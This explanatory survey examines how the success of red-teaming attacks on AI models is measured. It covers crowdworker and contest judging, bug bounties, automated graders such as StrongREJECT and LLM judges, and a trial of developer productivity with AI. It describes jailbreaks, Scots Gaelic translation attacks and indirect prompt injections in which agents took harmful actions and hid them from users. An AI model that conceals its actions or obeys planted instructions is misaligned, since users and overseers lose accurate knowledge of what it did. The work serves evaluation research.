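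### Second opinions on 1,000 attacks

Three reviewers also rated 1,000 of the attacks, all of them on two versions of the largest assistant. The researchers compared the ratings using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the attack and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Author of the attack and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
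| Three reviewers alone | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement. Some of the disagreement was only about degree, since kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.49 when the scale shrank to two categories.

Attackers also agreed with the reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other. This version of kappa uses the average agreement over all pairs of raters. Four raters make six pairs, three between two reviewers and three between the attacker and a reviewer. If chance agreement was the same for both kinds of pair, the attacker-reviewer pairs must have had a kappa of about 0.43 to lower the overall figure from 0.55 to 0.49.

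But the study does not report that authors gave higher ratings than reviewers, and kappa does not show the direction of a disagreement. The published figures therefore give no inflation ratio or false-success rate, and we can't tell from them whether 35% was too high.

The authors' lower agreement has several possible reasons. An author knew what the attack was meant to achieve and had put effort into it, while a reviewer had only the transcript. The reviewers also shared an online chat where they could ask questions and compare examples. They may have developed a common standard there, unknown to the authors, in which case the reviewers' higher agreement would not mean they were more accurate.

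One of the study's main findings depended on which rating the researchers used. They tested four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes. One kind was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. Larger models of this kind were harder to attack by the automated harmlessness score, but the crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds.

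It isn't obvious which measure to believe. This assistant was trained to give replies that a harmlessness model scored highly, and the researchers then tested it with the same kind of model, so they expected it to do well. The crowdworkers' ratings weren't connected to the training in this way, but they varied so much from person to person that they could have hidden a modest improvement. Crowdworkers may also have lowered their standard for a successful attack when an assistant gave them little to exploit.

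### Pay and expertise

Most of the crowdworkers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whatever ratings they gave themselves, so they had no direct financial reason to exaggerate, but they did have one to hurry. Some reused a template and changed only a word or two each time, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to wanting to complete more tasks. If such a template works, it can add dozens of successes to the total while revealing only one weakness. The reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, so they gained nothing by rushing.

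Some crowdworkers also tried to get technical information, such as how to make a weapon or an illegal drug. The researchers did not know whether the crowdworkers had the expertise to judge the answers. Someone without chemistry training could easily rate a fluent but useless answer as a complete success.

The same problem arose in a group of 916 attacks that tried to obtain private information about people. When the researchers checked some of the replies, they found that the assistant had invented addresses that did not appear to exist. These replies could reasonably count as successes in a test of whether the assistant was willing to give out private addresses, but not in a test of whether it had leaked any.

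### How many claims other people upheld

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) directly measured how often testers' claims were right on a different task. Paid crowdworkers wrote sentences meant to fool a language model. Each writer received a short passage and one of three labels (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither), and had to write a statement about the passage that fit the label. The model then classified the statement. If its answer differed from the assigned label, the writer had apparently fooled it.

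The writer, rather than the model, might have been wrong, so two other people also classified the statement, and a third broke ties. In one case, the passage described melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat. The writer intended the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" to be definitely incorrect, but the model classified it as definitely correct. The first verifier agreed with the writer, the second chose "neither", and the third agreed with the writer, so the model's answer counted as a verified error.

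The project ran three rounds, with a stronger model or group of models each time.

| Round | Apparent model errors | Verified model errors | Share verified | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 2.0 |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% | 1.9 |

The first two percentage columns are shares of all the statements the writers submitted. Overall, other people confirmed only about half of the apparent successes.

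A smaller share of the writers' claims were real in the second round than in the first, because the better models made less than half as many real mistakes. The share fell even though the writers' false-success rate also fell, from 14% to 9%, assuming that every claim the verifiers did not uphold was false. The third round used more varied texts, but its passages from Wikipedia, the source for the first two rounds, gave a similar ratio of 2.1.

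The inflation is probably somewhat lower than these ratios suggest. There are three possible answers, so the writer and the model could both be wrong, and the verified rate leaves out these cases even though the model made a mistake. It also leaves out statements on which the verifiers could not agree.

Nie and colleagues report kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 between the writers and the first two verifiers, which looks much better than the agreement in Anthropic's study. But they calculated these from the test data, which contained only statements that at least two verifiers had already upheld, so agreement on all the statements must have been lower.

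The writers earned a bonus only when the verifiers upheld a claim, so they had a financial reason to be careful. But a job ended as soon as the model disagreed with the writer. Until then, the writer had to keep trying, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Misjudging a statement could therefore also end the job sooner.

### Claims about harmful images

The kind of harm can strongly affect whether others agree with a tester's claim. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public competition in which people looked for innocent-sounding requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In the first round, 88 participants submitted 1,518 pairs of a request and a picture, and said what kind of harm each picture showed. Five professional raters then labeled every pair.

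| Kind of harm | Pictures labeled by participants | Labeled by at least one rater | Labeled by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

When a majority of raters is the reference standard, the inflation ratio is 1.1 for sexual images, 1.5 for violent images and 136 for stereotypes. However, the columns do not always count the same pictures. At least one rater saw hate symbols or harassment in 119 pictures, more than three times as many as the participants had labeled, so the participants may also have missed some harms.

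The raters may have missed real stereotypes, so their ratings don't show that participants imagined almost all of the ones they reported. The organizers suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they recognize as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Five raters who had never encountered a particular stereotype could all overlook it. The raters are a better reference standard for nudity, because recognizing it hardly depends on knowledge of stereotypes.

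In the competition, a participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the request safe and the picture unsafe, so an attack could earn part of a point when raters disagreed about whether it had succeeded.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to match raters to the subject of each conversation. Their 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and recorded whether it had broken an assigned rule. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, fact-checkers rated public affairs conversations, and people from the demographic group under attack usually rated attempts to produce hate speech or stereotypes. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. Everyone was paid for their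 time, so that nobody had a reason to rush.

The third person's opinion was not independent because they had read the other two first. But the explanations can show whether two raters disagreed about what the chatbot said or about what the rule meant, which kappa cannot show.

### Contests with judges

Public contests now attract far more testers than the early studies did, and many are open to almost anyone. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise in late 2024 that accepted any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. When prizes depend on the results, the organizers can't accept participants' claims about their own attacks without checking them.

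In the spring of 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or buying goods. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and that the judges accepted more than 62,000 of them, or 3.4%.

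Appeals of this kind mainly correct missed successes, because participants have a reason to contest a rejection but not to report that the judges wrongly accepted their attack. Rivals could not report these errors either, since the rules kept all submissions private until 30 days after the contest. To find false successes, the organizers would have to check accepted attacks themselves. They did apply a stricter AI judge before including any of the attacks in a permanent test set.

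The rules also limited double counting by letting each participant score only once on the main leaderboards for each combination of model and kind of misbehavior. Other contests have no appeals. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, the organizer's decision is final. Ties go to the participant with the higher share of successful submissions, which gives people a reason to hold back doubtful ones.

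*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people tried to mislead agents by planting instructions in material such as emails and web pages. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and the contest recorded when they submitted.

| Stage | Number | Share the judges accepted |
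|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submitted for judging | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Accepted | 8,648 | |

Participants made almost eight submissions for each accepted attack, but this ratio does not measure how much they overstated their success, because someone who was unsure whether an attack had worked could submit it to find out. The published success rates also count every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. Most probably were failures, since the participants had seen the responses and did not submit them, but some may have worked.

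The definition of success explains some of the rejections. For an attack to count in most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user. About 53% of the attacks that produced the harmful action in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also met the second condition, compared with 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only the harmful actions would report about twice as many successes against Gemini and four times as many against Claude. The attack success rate against Gemini would then be about eight times the rate against Claude, instead of 17 times.

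Duplicates are harder to handle because slightly altered copies can remain after exact ones are removed. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of attacks on the same model and scenario, but in a sample of accepted attacks they still found 63 nearly identical ones from one participant, which together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. All 63 may be real successes, but they use the same idea.

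The contest's broadest finding is that participants found at least one successful attack against every model, and it does not depend on exact counts. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI center helped analyze the data, stresses this finding. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Judges would have to have wrongly accepted all of those roughly 60 attacks to overturn the finding for that model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated a sample of the attacks, at least half of those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. The other repeats may have failed because a model's replies vary or because the judges had made a mistake the first time.

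These contests are still growing. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge, which it described as its largest prize pool yet.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws in software, and the software's developers usually decide which reports are valid. In August 2024 the DEF CON hacking conference held one for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write that the 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

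The reviewers sent most of the reports back at the first stage. A typical report showed one harmful reply of a kind the developers already knew about. A language model's replies vary, so one harmful reply may fall within a known failure rate. The reviewers wanted evidence of a systematic flaw that contradicted the model's documentation. These testers had often seen a real failure but overstated what it showed.

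When the reviewers spot-checked the data behind several reports, it contradicted the tester's argument. They could check because the contest's software had logged every request and reply, which also prevented testers from showing only the worst failures.

The payments affected what people sent in. On the first day, the reviewers introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants found they could mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the reviewers had stopped paying $50 for them. But the small awards also kept people interested. One security engineer began with single examples, learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and eventually earned $2,350.

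A rejected report could still have been right, since the reviewers included staff of the organization that had built the model. Volunteers helped participants argue their side, and the reviewers consulted specialists, such as legal experts, on reports they could not judge themselves. While reading the reports, the reviewers discovered that they had set the model's safety filter to be more permissive than intended. Some attacks that worked at the conference might therefore have failed under the intended settings.

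AI tools have since made reports much easier to write. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many poor AI-generated reports in 2025 that they closed their bounty program early in 2026. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that 20 submissions had arrived since the start of the year, seven of them within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security vulnerability.

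Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had tried to screen the people sending reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he first asked them to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts the next day. Their severity ratings didn't help either, because they labeled every report critical.

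The flood of bad reports had ended by April 2026, when Stenberg wrote in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* that most reports were now of high quality, although they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI. About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. If that rate had applied in January, there would have been about a 4% chance of finding no vulnerability in 20 independent reports.

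Even at the improved rate, curl receives more than six reports for each confirmed vulnerability. Many of the others describe real bugs that are not security problems, and some are detailed duplicates.

Closing the bounty may have discouraged people who only wanted the money, but it probably does not explain the whole improvement. In Stenberg's informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. Better AI tools could explain a change across so many projects, unlike the end of curl's own payments.

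## Automated graders of attacks on AI models

An automated test of an AI model can produce thousands of replies, so researchers use software to judge most of them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used LLM judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Only five papers had developed their own definition of a harmful reply, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the grader.

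### How the graders decide

One common list of refusal phrases has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A reply that only repeats the request or turns into gibberish usually contains none of them, so it counts as a successful attack. The list also includes "never" and "is not", so a full set of harmful instructions can count as a failed attack if it uses either phrase once.

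Some graders instead search for signs of agreement, such as the word "Sure". *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on replies that had failed in recognizable ways. The search for refusals marked as successful 88% of the replies that only reworded the request, and the search for agreement did the same for 85% of the replies that began by agreeing and then refused. These rates are approximate, because a language model picked out the failed replies and a few of them contained some harmful information.

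Rules like these are common in practical tools too. Garak, a widely used program, runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how many worked. Of its built-in graders, 82% follow fixed rules. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge regrade the replies that Garak had graded. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The LLM judge's accuracy was 89%, compared with 72% for Garak's graders, but accuracy was measured mainly against another language model's verdicts, so part of the gain may only reflect agreement between language models.

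A trained classifier doesn't depend on particular phrases, but it may fail on kinds of harm that its labeled examples didn't cover. Classifiers also differ in what they check. OpenAI's Moderation tool scores the reply alone. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, checks whether the reply is a clear example of what the attacker asked for.

Classifiers that detect toxic language can produce false successes when the toxic language isn't what the attacker asked for. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who asks for abuse of one ethnic group and gets abuse of another, or just swearing. These classifiers can also miss politely worded instructions for a crime. Wan and colleagues tested one such classifier on 1,040 replies and left it out of their comparison because it flagged only three, none of which were among the 48 real successes.

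An LLM judge can evaluate the request and the reply together. When it wrongly marks an attack as successful, the reply typically looks complete but has no useful content. In one of Chu and colleagues' examples, the reply tells the user to buy "the right ingredients" for a bomb and mix them in "the appropriate proportions", and in another, the reply gives flour and sugar as the ingredients.

### StrongREJECT

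*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much empty answers could inflate published results. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and had printed part of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the replies in full and found that most were vague or incoherent.

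They then compared nine graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attacks. Five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the median rating to run from 0 to 1. Few of the attacks worked on the first three models, so the researchers added a fourth, Dolphin, whose developers had removed its safety training, to get more real successes on which to test the graders.

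| Grader | Average score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| LLM judge asked whether the model refused | +0.35 |
| LLM judge asked about a category of harm (PICT) | +0.23 |
| LLM judge asked how harmful the reply is (GPT-4 Judge) | +0.21 |
| LLM judge asked about ethical, legal and safety violations (PAIR) | +0.15 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, as instructions for an LLM judge | +0.01 |
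| StrongREJECT, as a trained classifier | −0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −0.16 |

The phrase search scored replies too high by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank weaker attacks above stronger ones. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who used it to find the strongest attack would probably have picked a weak one.

StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues designed, gives credit only for useful answers. An LLM judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

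score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

They also found that attacks can make a model's answers worse, which helps explain the inflation. To separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability, they ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, which answered harmful requests even without an attack. They also applied the attacks to harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most. A grader that checks only for refusals is therefore likely to overstate the success of these attacks the most.

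A few attacks did work well. When the researchers counted only the most successful attack for each request, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models with safety training, including GPT-4o. These averages may be somewhat too high, since the highest of many scores is more likely to be one that the grader mistakenly set too high.

Souly and colleagues designed both StrongREJECT and the test on which it did so well. The HarmBench classifier, which came from another group, did about as well on the same data.

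### Eight graders on the same replies

The choice of grader still mattered in November 2026, when Wan and colleagues published their comparison of eight graders typical of the papers they had reviewed. Four of the graders were GPT-4o with different published instructions. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using each of two attacks. One attack added a string of optimized text to the request, and the other altered the model to suppress refusals. The graders then judged the 2,080 replies.

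The first author also labeled the 1,040 replies to the added-text attack and counted 48 successes. The totals and ratios below follow from the published error counts.

| Grader | Missed successes | False successes | Total reported | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 | 1.42 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 65 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria stated | 7 | 24 | 65 | 1.35 |
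| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 58 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 50 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 48 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria stated | 9 | 8 | 47 | 0.98 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 | 0.69 |

OpenAI Moderation reported 58 successes, only 10 more than the true total of 48, but 45 of the 58 were false. It also missed 35 real successes, so it made 80 errors in all. A grader that marked every attack as a failure would have made 48. GPT-4o with a 1–5 scale reported exactly the right total, although a third of the successes it reported were false.

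Some of these errors have clear causes. OpenAI Moderation often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were replies to requests for misinformation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were also replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

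Other disagreements were about what should count as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody.

The errors also changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. By OpenAI Moderation's labels, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama 3 look significantly more vulnerable. By the HarmBench classifier's labels, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, although that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

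Larger differences between attacks remained when the grader changed. Altering the model scored far higher than adding text to the request with all eight graders. But the success rates they gave for the altered models ranged from 66% to 97%, and nobody labeled those replies by hand, so it isn't clear which rates were most accurate.

The phrase search did much better in this experiment than in the StrongREJECT test, probably because the replies were easier to grade. Of the 1,040 labeled replies, 972 contained a refusal phrase, and all but seven of those were from failed attacks. The StrongREJECT test used many attacks that stopped the model from refusing but didn't get a useful answer, and a search for refusal phrases cannot detect that kind of failure.

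### Cutoffs and a single annotator

A judge that scores replies on a scale also needs a cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a success. With a cutoff of 3 on the 1–5 scale, GPT-4o's scores gave a success rate of 4.6%. Some papers count only the highest score, which lowered the rate to 1.3%, or about 14 successes instead of 48. Agreement with the human labels also fell, from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.31.

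The cutoff made little difference on the 0–10 scale, where the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2%, because GPT-4o gave most replies a score near 0 or 10. Its scores were therefore close to yes-or-no verdicts. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency in two other LLM judges, including StrongREJECT.

A low cutoff for success can make partial answers look like complete ones. Chu and colleagues regraded the results of five attacks as failed, partially successful or successful. For each attack, at most a quarter of the full and partial successes were complete answers. One attack had a published success rate above 93% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under their grading, the rate was 69% including partial answers, so the rate for complete answers was at most about 17%.

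The inflation ratios in Wan and colleagues' experiment also depend on one person's judgment. The first author labeled 520 other replies as a pilot, wrote the criterion, and then applied it unchanged to the 1,040 replies without seeing the graders' verdicts. These steps reduce the risk that the graders influenced the labels, but one annotator's labels can't show how often another person would have disagreed.

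The ratios are sensitive to such disagreements because there were so few successes. If a second annotator had accepted 20 more of the 1,040 replies, the real total would have been 68 and the phrase search's ratio would have been 1.00 instead of 1.42.

The criterion was also a compromise. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a success if the model agreed and gave steps toward the goal, even if the steps would not work. In one case, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, and the annotator marked the reply as a failure. For less serious requests, such as those for fake news, the reply had to be capable of causing harm. Counting weapons instructions only if they worked would have resulted in fewer successes, and so more inflation.

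The annotators' knowledge also limited how well they could judge responses. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. They treat their labels as one reference point rather than as the truth.

### Errors in both directions

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found the opposite error when testing the HarmBench classifier on other data, a set of 596 replies that HarmBench's developers had collected to check the classifier. Three people had labeled each reply, and Gao used the majority label. Gao also tested three small open models as LLM judges. The ratios below are recall divided by precision.

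| Grader | Precision | Recall | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 |

The Qwen models were usually right when they reported a success, but both missed most of the successful attacks. If these models had been the only graders, the attacks would have looked almost harmless. Gao did not adjust the judges' instructions to improve the results, and models this small are a poor guide to what stronger ones can do. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4o judges had a recall of 67% to 85%.

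The HarmBench classifier overstated the number of successes by 17% on Gao's data, understated it by 31% on Wan and colleagues' data, and had almost no average bias in the StrongREJECT test. The replies and the human criteria differed across the three tests, so even the direction of a grader's bias can change with them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a test on harder material. People labeled 6,642 replies that a version of StrongREJECT had judged harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. StrongREJECT had already filtered out most of the obvious refusals, so this result applies to doubtful replies rather than a typical mixture. The test also cannot show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

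The human labelers in that study counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked. Useless instructions therefore cannot explain all the false successes. In one comparison, an attack that makes many attempts at each request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after a correction for false successes.

People can also deliberately mislead both classifiers and LLM judges, so that the verdict changes while the harmful content stays the same.

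### Judges that accept wrong answers

Outside red teaming, several studies have found that LLM judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback that AI models had written on students' faulty programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a false-success rate above 75%.

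This leniency did little to inflate the totals, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones would have an inflation ratio of 1.02 on that feedback, but 7.7 if only 10% of the items were valid. A lenient judge that seems accurate on a strong model's work can therefore greatly overcount a weak model's valid items.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a larger share of the invalid feedback than any other judge (53.5%), but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

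Newer models have the same weakness on difficult material. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as judges of 1,019 records of AI agents trying to complete tasks on a computer. Three people labeled each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones. On the 284 hardest records, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models on questions with known answers, wrong answers accepted as correct made up 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors.

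But some judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, which gives an inflation ratio of 0.86. Some of the answers it rejected were accurate but lacked detail.

A lenient judge overstates success when it grades answers for correctness, but in red teaming it understates the success of attacks, because it accepts harmful replies as harmless. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, had four LLM judges look for violations in the same replies. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly reported, and in one setting Fanar missed about 20 for each false alarm. ChatGPT wrongly reported more violations than it missed.

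### Judges that favor their own answers

LLM judges also tend to prefer answers they wrote themselves. This is a problem only when the judge's own answer is worse, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the two cases using questions with known answers. Judges favored their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at answering.

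A judge that cannot answer a question may also fail to recognize another model's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains why judges seem to prefer their own answers in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which a judge had compared its own wrong answer with a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any real preference for its own work should disappear after the swap, while errors caused by a general inability to judge the question should remain.

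On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.3% of its vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across all the experiments, uncertainty of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual findings were no longer statistically significant.

In a test of helpfulness, Qwen2.5-32B gave 22.3% of its vote to its own inferior answers, and 11.9 points of this remained as self-preference after the correction. Using a different model as the judge should remove that part of the error, but it will not reduce the rest if the new judge is just as bad at the questions.

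### More judges, or better instructions

Combining the verdicts of several LLM judges helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. This makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

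The voting rule also matters. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges rejected 19% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised this to only 31%.

Another remedy is to tell the judge what a successful answer to each request must contain. Huang and colleagues wrote such guidelines for 200 harmful requests. Each guideline lists things that a useful answer must name and steps that it must explain, with an average of 4.3 points per request. The judge checks whether each point is present, rather than making one broad judgment about harm, and the score is the share of points it finds.

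With the guidelines, the false-success rate on the five kinds of failed reply that Huang and colleagues had identified was between 4% and 9%. When a general language model graded the same replies by HarmBench's method, its rates were between 13% and 64%. The guidelines also reduced missed successes, such as harmful answers that earlier LLM judges had marked as failures because they included safety warnings. Three judge models also gave more consistent scores, with at least 76% less variance than under the other LLM-based methods.

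Some of the attacks had published success rates above 90%, but the best average under the guidelines was about 30%. Correcting false successes explains only part of this drop, because Huang and colleagues also changed the requests and gave partial credit. An attack that obtained half of the listed points for every request would score 50% under the guidelines but might score 100% with a yes-or-no grader.

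Guidelines take work to write, and an answer could be dangerous in a way the writer did not foresee. Six safety experts reviewed Huang and colleagues' lists to reduce this risk. Two experts also labeled 700 replies and agreed with each other on 93% of them. The main judge model agreed with one expert on 97% and with the other on 95%, so on this material it agreed with each expert at least as often as they agreed with each other.

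Chu and colleagues automated part of this work by having a language model break each request into as many as five weighted questions. Their grader agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 replies when the only verdicts were success and failure, and on 86.3% when partial success was a separate verdict. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead removes irrelevant text from a reply before grading the rest, and reports an accuracy of 97.27% on 330 replies that were not refusals. Both groups measured accuracy on data they assembled themselves. The HarmBench classifier found 97% of the successes in its developers' data, but only 56% of those in Wan and colleagues' replies.

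## Software tasks: developers' estimates, automated tests and maintainers' reviews

The apparent success of AI on software tasks depends heavily on who or what assesses it, even though code should be easier to assess than a chatbot's reply because anyone can run it. Researchers have checked programmers' own estimates of how much AI helped them, the automated tests that determine benchmark scores, and the judgments of the maintainers who decide what goes into a project.

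### What developers believed about their own speed

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to these projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, for an average of five years.

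The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

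| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers' later estimate implies that they thought it had taken 80.

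The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer: their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Estimating the effect of AI was harder because they had to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe. The coin flip let the researchers estimate the difference from averages over many tasks.

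Screen recordings suggest one reason for the developers' mistake. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have assumed it was also faster. But Nate Rush, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain the gap.

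### Objections and a second trial

The sample of sixteen developers is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if AI added only 2% to the time, the developers' estimate would be too optimistic by 22 percentage points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that they overestimated AI's help than evidence of the exact size of the slowdown.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down about as much as the others. Some said they used AI more than usual because of the experiment, and their results were also similar to the rest. AI may have led developers to do more than a task required, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use it. If some of that extra code was useful, measuring only time understates what AI contributed.

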